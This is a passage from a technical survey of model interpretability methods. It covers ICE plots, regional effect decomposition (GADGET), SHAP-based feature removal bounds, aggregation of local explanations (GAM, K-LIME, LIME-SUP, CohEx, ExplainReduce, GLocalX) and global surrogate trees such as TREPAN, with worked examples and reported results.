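
Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome's slope with respect to X₂ is −5 when X₃ is negative and +5 otherwise, then trained a model made of many small decision trees on 1,000 points. The model's partial dependence plot suggested that X₂ had no meaningful association with the prediction, while its ICE plot showed two sets of roughly straight lines, one rising and one falling.

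Goldstein and colleagues found a subtler case in the Boston housing data, where a random forest predicted the median home value in each census tract. The partial dependence plot for the age of the homes was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight decline. Many of the individual curves rose or fell, but this was hard to see because they started at different heights, so the researchers shifted every curve to start from the same point. The shifted curves ended up to 14 per cent of the full range of home values apart. Plotting the slopes showed that age had almost no effect below about 60 and effects in both directions above it. When they coloured the curves by the number of rooms, they saw that predicted values rose with age in tracts with larger homes and fell with age in tracts with smaller ones.

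ICE plots also indicate when a global summary is accurate. If a feature doesn't interact with any other, all its curves have the same shape and differ only in height, so the average curve has the right shape for every input. If the curves are also straight, a single slope describes the feature's effect. The partial dependence plot cannot confirm this, because curves with different shapes can have the same average as curves with identical shapes.

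Someone with 500 features will not read 500 plots, and a plot with a thousand overlapping curves may be hard to interpret. The plots show that a feature interacts with another, but not which one. They also rely on predictions for combinations of values that may never occur, such as a tract with very old homes but otherwise the characteristics of a new suburb.

### Splitting the average by region

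*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "aggregation bias" for the information lost by averaging individual effects that differ. Its method, GADGET, looks for a few regions of the data within which the individual effects agree. It first shifts each ICE curve so that its mean is zero, which removes differences in height. It then measures the disagreement in a region as the sum of the squared distances between the curves and their average. It tries every split on every candidate feature, keeps the one that leaves the least disagreement, and repeats this inside each new region.

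In the electricity example, a single split on home type would remove all the disagreement about temperature. Herbinger and colleagues tested a similar reversal, in which the slope for X₁ was +3 or −3, depending on whether X₃ was positive. They trained a small neural network on 500 points, and the average curve for X₁ was nearly horizontal. GADGET split the data at X₃ = −0.003, almost exactly the true boundary, and this split removed 98.6 per cent of the disagreement about X₁.

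GADGET also works with SHAP values, but their slopes in the two regions were half as steep as the ICE slopes because SHAP divides the interaction effect between X₁ and X₃. This division matters more when three or four features interact, since each feature's share is smaller. In a simulation with such interactions and a tree-based model, GADGET made a second level of splits in about 90 per cent of runs when it recalculated the SHAP values inside each new region, but in only 10 per cent when it did not. An analyst who groups existing SHAP values without recalculating them could therefore miss the more complicated interactions.

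For a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, the average curve for the hour of the day hid two opposite patterns. On working days, rentals peaked at rush hour and dropped around noon and in the afternoon. On other days the pattern was reversed. Splitting the data into two regions, working days and other days, removed 88 per cent of the disagreement.

The other dataset concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants by their risk of reoffending. Herbinger and colleagues trained their own model to predict whether a defendant had a high score for violent reoffending, using 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants. On average, the predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American defendants and for women. GADGET split the data into four regions by age and number of prior crimes. The differences by ethnicity and gender were small in two regions, but larger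 among people over 32 with more prior crimes and people under 32 with fewer. Ranking ethnicity by its average effect would have understated its role for those two groups. These results describe only the researchers' model, which imitates the COMPAS scores.

In flood research, *Local Spatial TreeSHAP* (2026) found that using one global average prediction as the baseline for every area inflated the SHAP values, mainly because some areas were already more developed than others. Plots of purely local values were too scattered to read. Grouping areas by their level of urbanisation showed that the same variable followed different curves in different groups.

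Regions can also mislead when features are correlated, because GADGET may split on a feature that has no part in the interaction. This happened in one simulation until Herbinger and colleagues added a test that compares each feature's disagreement with the amount that arises by chance, which they estimate by shuffling the outcomes and retraining the model. Correlation also makes ICE curves extend into areas without data, so for strongly correlated features the researchers suggest a different type of curve that measures only small changes around observed inputs.

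### Can a low score justify dropping a feature?

The mistakes above matter most when an analyst removes a feature because its score is low. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave a counterexample showing that even a score of zero doesn't guarantee that removal is safe. They also worked out how small a score has to be for removal to be safe once the analyst has shuffled each column.

Suppose a model has d features and its outputs lie between 0 and 1. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use this feature has a mean squared difference from the model of less than d²ε. The analyst must use the shuffled data both to calculate the SHAP values and to average them. For KernelSHAP, the bound gains a term for the error from a limited sample.

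The bound is valid but loose. For a model of this kind, a constant prediction of 0.5 never has a mean squared error above 0.25, so the bound is useful only when d²ε is below 0.25. That requires a score below 0.0025 with 10 features and below 0.000025 with 100. Many scores that look negligible on a bar chart would be far above these limits. A feature with such a score might still be safe to drop, but the theorem would not establish that.

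The bound also applies to an average over shuffled data. In the four-point version of the counterexample, the real points make up half of the shuffled data, so the error on them could be twice the bound. With many correlated features, realistic combinations may be a tiny fraction of the shuffled data, and the error on them could be many times the bound. The average can also hide large changes for a small group. If removing a feature changed the prediction by 0.5 for one person in a thousand and had no effect on the others, the mean squared difference would be only 0.00025.

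When the features are independent, shuffling leaves the distribution unchanged, so ordinary mean absolute SHAP already meets the condition. In the 50/50 electricity example, temperature scores 0.40, so an analyst following the theorem would keep it even though its signed average weight is zero. The theorems cover SHAP but not pooled LIME weights. Amoukou and Brunel cite a result that the LIME coefficient of an important feature can drop to zero when the analyst changes one parameter of the method, so a low LIME score calls for at least as much caution as a low SHAP score.

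Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing features, and say that better methods exist. In ten scientific studies that used mean absolute SHAP, they found that researchers were careful about deleting features, and most used the scores to decide which features to study further. In one study of wastewater treatment, the researchers looked more closely at the top 4 of 32 features. This is less risky than deleting features because the model keeps all 32, but the researchers could easily miss an important effect among the other 28.

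### What a ranking is still good for

A ranking can still be useful as a quick first check. One of the developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed called the ranking of features somewhat arbitrary, but thought it could still show whether a model was "relying on reasonable features". The word "Posting" near the top of a list would be enough of a warning. A high mean absolute weight is good evidence that the model uses a feature somewhere, but a low one is much weaker evidence that it does not.

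Rankings are also hard to avoid when a model has hundreds of features, because nobody can examine a plot of each. An analyst can use several statistics together to choose which plots to examine. On the Adult data, capital loss jumped from eighth place to second, which was enough to prompt a closer look.

The four statistics do not test for reversals, but the analyst can easily check for them in a pooled LIME table by dividing the absolute value of a feature's signed average weight by its mean absolute weight. The ratio is 1 if the feature always works in the same direction and 0 if its effects cancel completely. In the 80/20 example it is 0.6. If all the weights are the same size, the share that goes against the majority is (1 − ratio)/2, or 20 per cent in this example.

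Calculating these extra numbers takes almost no extra computation once the local explanations exist, but someone has to read them. The most common worry among the seven participants was time. One said that developers in industry are often under too much time pressure to explore more than the usual ranking, and that, having seen the alternatives, they ought to be more vigilant.

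## Can a few local models describe a model better than one ranking?

In the electricity example, two local surrogates reproduce the black-box model exactly, one for homes with air conditioning and one for homes with electric heating. An analyst who has both surrogates and knows which homes each one fits can predict the model's output for any home on any day, but cannot predict any output from a ranking that puts temperature first.

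Most models need more than two surrogates, and the analyst rarely knows in advance how to divide the inputs among them. Some methods group similar explanations, some split the inputs into regions and fit a model in each, and some search a large set of surrogates for the few that predict best.

### Grouping similar explanations

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, introduced Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), which produces a few typical explanations and the number of inputs that each one represents. It takes local explanations from LIME or a similar method and treats each as a ranking of the features:

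1. Take the absolute weights in each explanation and divide them by their total, so that they add up to 1.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of explanations by comparing their rankings.
3. Choose K explanations at random as the centres, or medoids, of K groups.
4. Assign every explanation to its nearest medoid. Then make the new medoid of each group the member with the smallest total distance to the others, and repeat until the groups settle.

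The usual distance is a weighted form of Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of features that two rankings put in opposite orders. For explanations π and σ,

d(π, σ) = Σ_{i<j} w_i w_j · 1[π and σ rank i and j in opposite orders], where w_i = π_i σ_i.

Suppose one loan explanation gives income a weight of 0.6, debt 0.3 and age 0.1. A second explanation swaps the first's weights for income and debt, and a third swaps the first's weights for debt and age. The second is 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324 away from the first, and the third is 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 away, so disagreement about the top features counts for much more than disagreement about the lower ones. For large datasets, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend a version of Spearman's rho, which is faster to compute.

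Because GAM drops the signs, it can't separate the two kinds of home in the electricity example. If the surrogates use temperature alone, every explanation becomes "temperature, 100 per cent", and all the homes end up in one group. GAM can find groups where the model relies on different features, but not groups where it uses the same feature in opposite ways.

The distance also fails for sparse explanations. If a feature has a weight of zero in either explanation, w_i is zero and the feature drops out of the sum. In the film example, the explanation of Review 1 puts "superb" first and that of Review 3 puts "dull" first, but neither word appears in both. The two explanations share only "plot" and "the", and rank them in the same order, so their distance is zero. The Kendall distance between every pair of the five reviews is also zero. Ibrahim and colleagues designed the method for data in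 which every feature appears in every explanation, so it suits dense tables, whereas submodular pick needs sparse explanations.

### Testing GAM on data with known groups

Ibrahim and colleagues generated data with two features, A and B, and two classes. Only A separated the classes for some inputs, and only B did for the rest. They trained a small neural network to 99 per cent accuracy, explained 2,000 held-out inputs with LIME and ran GAM with several values of K. The silhouette score, which compares how close each member is to its own group and to other groups, was best at K = 2.

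| Test | Weight on A | Weight on B | Inputs in group | Planted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.93 | 0.07 | 953 | about 1,000 |
| | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1,047 | about 1,000 |
| Unbalanced | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1,436 | about 1,500 |
| | 0.13 | 0.87 | 564 | about 500 |

GAM found both groups and nearly the right sizes. The test was easy because the two kinds of input were far apart and relied on different features, but the result still depended on the local method. With Integrated Gradients, which attributes a prediction by comparing the input with a baseline input, the balanced data split into groups of 610 and 1,390, so at least 390 inputs were in the wrong group. Ibrahim and colleagues got this result only after searching for a neutral baseline. With DeepLIFT, a related method, both the groups and their weights varied greatly with the baseline.

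On real data it is harder to tell whether the groups are right. For a network that classified iris flowers, three groups had a silhouette score of 0.95, compared with 0.65 for two and 0.78 for four. The three groups matched the three species with one exception. Ibrahim and colleagues also compared the medoids with logistic regressions and found broad agreement, but petal length had the largest regression coefficient for setosa (1.66) and a weight of only 0.03 in the setosa medoid. They point out that the mismatch doesn't prove GAM wrong, because two classifiers can learn different patterns. This also means the comparison can't confirm GAM's results where the two agree.

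The groups for a network that identified poisonous mushrooms differ between two versions of the paper, and they suggest different accounts of how the network works. In the conference version, the DeepLIFT groups are nearly alike, and odour is the most important feature in the two largest, which contain 85 per cent of the inputs. In the preprint, which describes choosing a baseline that gives a nearly neutral prediction, spore-print colour is the most important feature for 54 per cent of inputs and odour for the rest.

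### GAM against SP-LIME among credit practitioners

Ibrahim and colleagues ran their user studies on home equity credit applications. They trained a network on seven useful features and three columns of random noise, removed the feature names and showed 55 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a bar chart of GAM's explanation. When asked to remove the three least important features, the workers chose the noise 94 per cent of the time. In another task, 55 workers picked the top five features for each of two groups, with 97 per cent accuracy for one group and 92 per cent for the other. These results show that GAM ranked the noise last and that people could read its charts, but a single pooled ranking might have done as well on the first task.

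In the more relevant study, Ibrahim and colleagues showed 55 credit modelling practitioners explanations from GAM and from SP-LIME, which had a budget of B = 2, and asked which allowed them to improve the model more intuitively. The charts showed the real feature names but did not identify the methods. The answers split almost equally between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference, with about 18 people each.

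That result is no evidence that grouping helps, though a study this small could easily miss a modest difference. The study also measured preference, which the hotel review experiment showed is a poor substitute for performance. Participants did not have to improve a credit model or predict its decisions.

### Dividing up the inputs: K-LIME and LIME-SUP

An analyst can also group the inputs instead of the explanations and fit one simple model to each group. The software company H2O.ai built this into its products as K-LIME, which *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI* (Hall, Gill and colleagues, 2017) describes. According to the company's guide *Interpreting a Model*, K-LIME uses k-means to divide the training data into clusters of similar inputs. It then fits a penalised linear model to the black-box model's predictions in each cluster, and one more to its predictions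 on the whole dataset. It tries different numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the highest R², the share of variance in the black-box predictions that the cluster models explain.

K-LIME fits each surrogate to a cluster of real inputs instead of to perturbed copies of a single input, so the surrogates take little compute to fit and are easy to count. However, k-means groups inputs by their similarity to one another and ignores the black-box model's predictions. Suppose K-LIME divides the 80/20 electricity data into two clusters, with home type coded as 0 or 1. Temperature varies more than home type, so k-means separates warm days from cold ones, and each cluster contains both types of home. Fitting a linear model on both features in each cluster explains about 77 per cent of the variance, compared with 36 per cent for a single linear model for all the data. Splitting by home type would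 explain all of it. If the analyst rescaled both columns to the same spread, k-means would split by home type, but only by luck, since the black-box model would be the same in both cases.

By default, K-LIME clusters on at most the top quarter of the features, ranked by their importance in a random forest surrogate, unless the dataset has six features or fewer. This keeps irrelevant columns out of the distance calculation, but the features that can define the regions then depend on a single ranking.

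*Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)* (2018) proposed choosing the splits based on the black-box model's behaviour. LIME-SUP grows a tree and fits a simple model in each node. It splits a node where this improves the fit and stops when a linear model fits well enough. In the electricity example, the first split would be on home type, and the tree would stop there with two exact models. The path of splits leading to each region also describes that region.

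The paper reports that both of its versions of LIME-SUP approximated the black-box model better than K-LIME and usually gave more meaningful partitions and more stable trees. The inventors made this comparison themselves, but the result is plausible because a method that uses the black-box model's outputs to draw the boundaries should fit those outputs better with the same number of local models. *MeLIME* (2020), which introduces another LIME variant, also says that supervised partitioning can improve the explanations.

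H2O.ai later offered a version of LIME-SUP alongside K-LIME. The guide *MLI for Regular (Non-Time-Series) Experiments* describes a shortcut in which the software takes the regions from a decision tree surrogate and then fits a linear model in each leaf. An ordinary decision tree predicts one constant per leaf, so it chooses splits based on changes in the average output rather than the slope. The two types of home have the same average output, so such a tree would split on temperature first and on home type second, producing four exact linear models when two would be enough.

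### Recomputing explanations inside each cohort

The choice of regions can also change the local explanations. LIME perturbs an input without regard to its region's boundaries, and SHAP compares the input with a baseline that usually covers the whole dataset. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a group of inputs with a shared explanation a cohort, and argues that this explanation should not change if the model changes only outside the cohort.

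In the electricity example, temperature had a SHAP value of only −0.4 for a heated home on a day when x₁ was 2, because the baseline included homes with air conditioning. If the analyst recomputes the values using only heated homes, temperature's value becomes the full −2. Herbinger and colleagues found a similar benefit from recalculating SHAP values within GADGET's regions.

CohEx makes this recalculation part of the search for cohorts:

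1. Choose k inputs at random as centres and assign every other input to the nearest one.
2. Recompute each local explanation using only the data in its cohort, and average the results within each cohort.
3. Move, add or remove centres to make the explanations within each cohort more alike, with a penalty for using more cohorts than the analyst wants.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score stops improving, then start again from new random centres and keep the best result.

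Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with VINE, which groups inputs whose explanations are similar, and REPID, which splits the data with a tree. On hourly bicycle rental data, they used SHAP as the local explanation method and four cohorts.

| | Variation within cohorts (lower is better) | Change when the model changes elsewhere (lower is better) | Agreement between reruns (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
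| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
| CohEx without recomputing | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

For the middle column, the researchers built versions of the model that behaved identically inside a cohort but sometimes gave random outputs outside it. CohEx's explanations changed far less than the others, as the recalculation is meant to ensure. Part of CohEx's lead in the first column may only reflect scale. Predictions are usually closer to their own cohort's average than to the overall average, so recomputed SHAP values and the differences between them tend to be smaller. On the other two tasks, a small synthetic one and handwritten digits, CohEx had little or no advantage in variation over the best alternative, REPID with GALE's homogeneity weighting.

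The last column shows the adjusted Rand index, which is 100 per cent for identical groupings and about zero for chance agreement. Two runs of CohEx on the same data and model can produce quite different cohorts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to describe the model by its cohorts. Meng and colleagues leave this for future work. REPID's tree gave the same cohorts every time.

### ExplainReduce: keeping the surrogates that predict best

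Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki noticed that a local surrogate often predicts the black-box output well for many inputs besides the one it was built to explain. Most surrogates in a large set are therefore redundant, and a small proxy set might replace them all. Their procedure, *ExplainReduce*, chooses the proxy set from surrogates that have already been fitted.

The method starts with a loss matrix, L. Each row is a surrogate, each column is an input, and the entry L_ij is the error of surrogate i when it predicts the black-box output for input j. Because L contains errors, whereas the explanation matrix W contains weights, L can be used to compare different kinds of surrogates, including linear models and rules, as long as they make predictions.

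The five film reviews show how this works. The intercept of Review 1's surrogate was 0.05. Suppose the others are 0.45 for Reviews 2 and 4 and 0.60 for Reviews 3 and 5, and that each surrogate exactly matches the model's output for its own review. Those outputs are then 0.99, 0.19, 0.44, 0.19 and 0.64, and the absolute errors are:

| Surrogate from | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Review 5 | Mean |
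|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Review 2 or 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Review 3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Review 5 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.29 |

From such a table, the analyst can choose k surrogates with any of three objectives. All three use the greedy loop from submodular pick.

**Maximum coverage** means choosing surrogates that cover as many inputs as possible within a chosen error limit, ε. With ε = 0.1, the surrogate from Review 3 covers three reviews, more than any other. The surrogate from Review 2 covers the remaining two, so together they cover all five.

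**Minimum loss.** The aim is the lowest average error when each input uses its best surrogate in the set S:

𝓛(S) = (1/n) Σ_j min_{i in S} L_ij

The loop starts with Review 1, which has the lowest average error, and then adds Review 2, for an average error of 0.04. Reviews 2 and 3 together would have reached 0.01, so the greedy choice misses the best pair.

**Balanced.** The aim is a mixture of the two, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

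U(S) = λ · coverage(S) + (1 − λ) · (𝓛_base − 𝓛(S)) / 𝓛_base

Here 𝓛_base is the average loss of a reference point, such as a single starting model. With λ = 0.5 and 𝓛_base = 1, which is the largest possible error for a probability, the loop picks Review 3 and then Review 2.

The 63 per cent guarantee covers all three objectives, but for minimum loss it applies to the reduction in loss rather than the loss itself. If the reference loss is 1 and the best proxy set has a loss of zero, the guarantee allows a greedy set with a loss of up to 0.37. Greedy selection does better in practice. Seppäläinen and colleagues compared it with the exact solution for choosing five of 100 LIME surrogates on four datasets. This is about the largest problem an exact search can handle, because there are 75 million possible sets. Greedy coverage averaged 97 to 99 per cent of the optimum. The greedy loss on the training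 data was 1.25 to 2.08 times the lowest possible, but the gap narrowed on held-out data.

### Checking predictions or counting features

Submodular pick chose Reviews 1 and 3 from the same five. Their surrogates cover only 60 per cent of the reviews, because both give "plot" a positive weight and so predict too high a probability for Reviews 2 and 4. A second review with "plot" adds nothing to feature coverage, but input coverage requires it because no other surrogate predicts Reviews 2 and 4 closely enough. A reader who sees Reviews 2 and 3 learns that "plot" can raise or lower the predicted probability.

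But that reader never sees "superb", which has the largest weight in the table. The surrogate from Review 3 has no term for "superb" but predicts 0.94 for Review 1, close to the true 0.99, because of its high intercept and its weight for "plot". An objective based only on predictions can therefore accept a surrogate that gets the right output from the wrong features. Submodular pick may be better for finding spurious words like "Posting", while ExplainReduce is better for predicting what the model will do.

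### Four planted models and twelve datasets

In their simplest test, Seppäläinen and colleagues generated four clusters of inputs, gave each its own random linear model and added noise to the outputs. They produced local explanations with SmoothGrad and used the maximum coverage objective to reduce them to a set of proxies. The proxies' coefficients were close to those of the four original models, and most test inputs were assigned to the correct proxy. As in the GAM test, the groups were separate in the input space, so an input's neighbours usually followed the same rule.

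They also tried a random forest that distinguishes jets of particles produced by quarks from those produced by gluons in simulated collisions. Four proxies from 500 explanations agreed with physical theory, for example by treating wider jets as more gluon-like. The proxies resembled the averages of five clusters from their earlier study of the same data.

The main experiments used six regression and six classification datasets, with between 2,059 and 266,421 rows each. The black-box models included neural networks, random forests, boosted trees and a support vector regressor. The researchers measured fidelity as a loss, so lower is better, on inputs not used to make the explanations.

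The loss fell quickly up to about five proxies and then levelled off. With five or so, the loss on most datasets was as low as with the full set of 500 explanations, and sometimes lower. The minimum loss and balanced objectives gave the lowest loss, and the balanced objective had almost as much coverage as the maximum coverage objective. All three did better than choosing surrogates at random. The results changed little over a wide range of values for λ and ε.

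Five surrogates can describe a model better on new inputs than the 500 they came from. One likely reason is that each new input is explained with the surrogate of a nearby training input. A surrogate that fits one input perfectly may fail a short distance away, while each of the five proxies already fits many inputs.

### The comparison with other ways of combining

Seppäläinen and colleagues compared the balanced version with submodular pick and with two methods that work only for classifiers. One, from *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020), is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose whole-number variables here record whether to keep each explanation. Li and colleagues trade off coverage and fidelity directly and solve the problem with commercial software. They report that it beat existing aggregation methods on both measures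 for every budget they tried. They count an input as covered if it lies within a set radius of a kept explanation, so the method needs a sensible distance between inputs. A nearby explanation may still predict the input badly, so a separate term penalises wrong classes.

The other is GLocalX, by Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), which merges local rules such as "if age is at least 50 and the applicant is an office clerk, deny the loan". It repeatedly tries to merge the two sets of rules that cover the most similar inputs. Where their rules agree on the outcome, it relaxes the conditions, so the rule above and "if age is at least 40, deny" become "if age is at least 40, deny". Where rules conflict, it narrows the less accurate one to reduce the overlap. It keeps a merge only if the merge doesn't worsen a score that rewards accuracy and penalises long rules, and at the end it discards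 rules with low fidelity. Fidelity here is the share of inputs on which the rules and the black-box model agree, so higher is better. For a random forest trained on the Adult data, GLocalX reached a fidelity of 0.902 with 10 rules, compared with 0.935 for a pruned decision tree with 26 rules and 0.959 for a full tree with 926. Keeping all the local rules without merging them gave 0.876, so adding more explanations does not by itself improve the summary.

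| Method | What it needs | What it selects for | Time to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainReduce | Surrogates that make predictions | Small errors and high input coverage | Seconds |
| Submodular pick | Sparse feature weights | Important features shown at least once | Seconds |
| Li and colleagues | A classifier and a distance between inputs | Nearby inputs and few wrong classes | Hundreds or thousands of seconds |
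| GLocalX | A classifier and local rules | Short, accurate merged rules | Hundreds or thousands of seconds |

Seppäläinen and colleagues found that ExplainReduce matched or beat the other methods on every dataset except Telescope, where GLocalX was slightly ahead. They ran all the methods on the same hardware but report only rough running times. They acknowledge that the comparison with GLocalX is weak because the initial rules were poor predictors and every method could match the full set with very few of them.

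The scores also favour ExplainReduce because it directly optimises the loss and coverage that the researchers measured. Submodular pick does worse at predicting outputs for other inputs, but it isn't designed to do this. Seppäläinen and colleagues did not test whether people understand a model better after reading five proxies. On the Adult data, a single global linear model had a lower loss on held-out inputs than even the full set of local surrogates.

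### Which surrogate should explain a new input?

A proxy set needs a rule for choosing which proxy to use for each input. ExplainReduce assigns each input in the original data to the proxy with the smallest error. For a new input, it finds the most similar original input by Euclidean distance and uses that input's proxy. Seppäläinen and colleagues call this simple method obviously limited but found that it worked reasonably well. They advise users to choose a distance that suits their data.

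Euclidean distance has the same problem here as in K-LIME. Suppose the electricity data also had ten irrelevant features, each as variable as temperature. The average squared distance between two homes would be 22, and a different type of heating would add only 1. The nearest neighbour of a heated home would often have air conditioning, so the proxy for air conditioning would be used and would predict 2 on a day when the true output is −2.

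Instead of using the distance, an analyst could run the black-box model on the input and choose the proxy whose output is closest. But that makes the match less meaningful. Suppose five "surrogates" ignore the input and always predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For any classifier that outputs one probability, at least one of them is always within 0.1 of the answer, so their input coverage is 100 per cent even though they explain nothing. Real surrogates are better than constants, but any coverage figure is inflated in the same way if each input is matched to its best surrogate after the model's output is known. The held-out losses are stronger evidence because there the assignment doesn't depend on that output.

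Methods that define their regions by rules largely avoid this problem. A LIME-SUP tree assigns each new input to one model. In GLocalX, an input that satisfies several rules gets the outcome of the most accurate one, and an input that satisfies none gets a default answer with no explanation.

### How many models, and for which inputs?

All of these methods leave the number of summaries partly to the analyst, but their guidance differs. GAM uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are, not how well their medoids describe the model. K-LIME maximises R² on the data it fits, which tends to favour more clusters. CohEx requires the analyst to supply an expected number. With ExplainReduce, the analyst can plot the loss against k and choose the point where the curve levels off. None of these numbers is a count of the distinct ways the black-box model works. For example,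 a smooth curve such as x₁² has no separate parts, but approximating it with straight lines takes several lines, and a tighter error limit requires more of them.

Even with a well-chosen number of proxies, it may be hard to describe in words which inputs each one covers. ExplainReduce ignores where the inputs lie, so the inputs assigned to one proxy may be scattered across the data. Seppäläinen and colleagues name this as its main limitation and propose a two-dimensional map that places inputs sharing a proxy together. VINE can also put distant inputs in the same group, because it groups them only by their explanations. CohEx guarantees that its cohorts occupy separate areas, but a definition like "closer to this centre than to the other three" is hard to interpret when there are a dozen features. Meng and colleagues suggest that future versions could define cohorts by rules.

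An analyst can check whether each proxy's region can be described simply by training a small decision tree to predict which proxy each input uses. In the electricity example, one split on home type would classify almost every input correctly. If a tree with four or five splits does nearly as well on real data, its branches can describe the regions and assign new inputs without a nearest-neighbour search. If the tree does badly, the proxies may still predict accurately, but the analyst can't tell people in advance which proxy will apply to them.

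## When is it better to fit one global surrogate directly?

A global surrogate needs one round of training instead of hundreds of local fits, so it usually makes sense to try one first. If a small decision tree matches the black-box model's decisions on 95 per cent of new inputs, local explanations may add little, unless the other 5 per cent are the cases that matter most. A poor match means either that the surrogate had too few inputs to learn from or that the black-box model does something the surrogate's simple form can't express.

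### How to fit and score one

1. Gather inputs. They can be training data with the labels removed, new unlabelled data or artificial inputs.
2. Run the black-box model on each input and record its output.
3. Train a simple model, such as a tree or a linear regression, to predict those outputs.
4. Measure fidelity on inputs that step 3 did not use.

LIME fits a surrogate around one input and gives most weight to the altered copies that most resemble it. A global surrogate usually gives every input equal weight, so it fits the common kinds of input best and may describe a rare group badly. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can smooth away regions where the model behaves differently. The paper's objective is to minimise the surrogate's error plus λ times its complexity, so a larger λ gives a simpler and usually less faithful surrogate.

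Fidelity is different from accuracy, which compares predictions with the true answers. A surrogate can be very faithful to a model that is often wrong.

### Extracting a tree by asking for more data

Tree extraction goes back to TREPAN, an algorithm for neural networks that Craven and Shavlik (1996) presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. In ordinary tree learning, every split divides the data, so the lowest splits depend on very few examples. TREPAN avoids this problem by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a split and labelling them with the network. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each split.

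TREPAN also chooses where to grow the tree. It expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that 40 per cent of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 0.9, scores 0.04. A node that only 10 per cent reach, with a fidelity of 0.5, scores 0.05 and goes first. Splits can combine several conditions, for example "at least two of these three", which keeps the trees short.

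Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes, tested them on four datasets, and compared them with trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned from the true labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
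| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees every time, although the difference was not statistically significant for the promoters. They were also smaller. On the protein-coding data they averaged 10 internal nodes, compared with 155 for C4.5.

The trees vary more in how well they describe the networks. On the promoter data, the tree agreed with the true answers more often than with the network, so someone who read it might learn more about promoters than about the network. The networks were also tiny by later standards, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units. When TREPAN generates inputs, it draws each feature separately, as if the features were independent, so some splits may describe how the network treats combinations that never occur. Shuffled columns cause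 the same problem for SHAP.

To generate more realistic inputs, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data, so that values that occur together in a cluster of real inputs tend to occur together in the generated ones. At each node of the tree, their algorithm samples inputs that satisfy the node's conditions, labels them and finds the split that best separates the classes. They proved that, as the number of samples grows, the tree converges to the one the same procedure would build with unlimited data.

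On six classification problems, the new method's trees had fidelity scores from 0.842 to 0.997 on the F1 measure, compared with 0.818 to 0.967 for trees from CART, a standard algorithm. The new method scored higher on all six, but five of the gains were between 0.003 and 0.033. The largest gain, from 0.818 to 0.900, was on a prostate cancer dataset with only 97 patients. The random forest on that dataset scored just 0.749 against the true labels, so the tree closely matched a mediocre model.

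Bastani and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm extracts the same tree each time. They extracted ten trees from one random forest and counted how often corresponding nodes had the same split. The splits matched 52 per cent of the time with 2,000 samples per node and 67 per cent with 20,000, compared with 22 and 25 per cent for an older method that also generates new data. Even with 20,000 samples, about a third of the nodes changed from one extraction to the next, so an analyst shouldn't read much into any single split.

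### Reading a fidelity score

A fidelity score can mean little by itself. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool for querying decision trees. The tool can also handle other models by first fitting a surrogate tree. For an XGBoost model (an ensemble of boosted trees) that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, a surrogate tree of depth 3, which has at most eight leaves, had a fidelity of 0.921 on held-out data. GLocalX's ten merged rules reached 0.902 on a similar task, though with a different black-box model.

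Whether a fidelity of 0.921 is good depends on how often the black-box model gives its most common answer. If it puts 80 per cent of people in the lower income group, a tree with no splits has a fidelity of 0.80, and the eight-leaf tree removes about 60 per cent of the remaining disagreement. If it puts 92 per cent there, the eight-leaf tree is barely more faithful than a tree with no splits. An analyst should therefore report the fidelity of a constant prediction alongside the surrogate's.

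A surrogate can score highly without using the same features as the black-box model. In the same example, the surrogate tree used capital gain and education, while a tree trained on the real labels used capital gain and age. *ReasonX* treats the surrogate as a stand-in for the XGBoost model in this comparison. But a tree of depth 3 can use only a few features, and it may omit age because education was slightly more useful at one split, even if the XGBoost model uses age for many people.

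The simplest way to raise fidelity is to allow a larger tree. Vidal and Schiffer (2020), cited in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), showed how to compile any random forest or boosted ensemble into the smallest single tree with exactly the same outputs, though that tree may still be too large for anyone to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* suggests that an analyst who needs a complex surrogate should add readable summaries of it, but the analyst then has to summarize a complex model again.

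### One curve per feature

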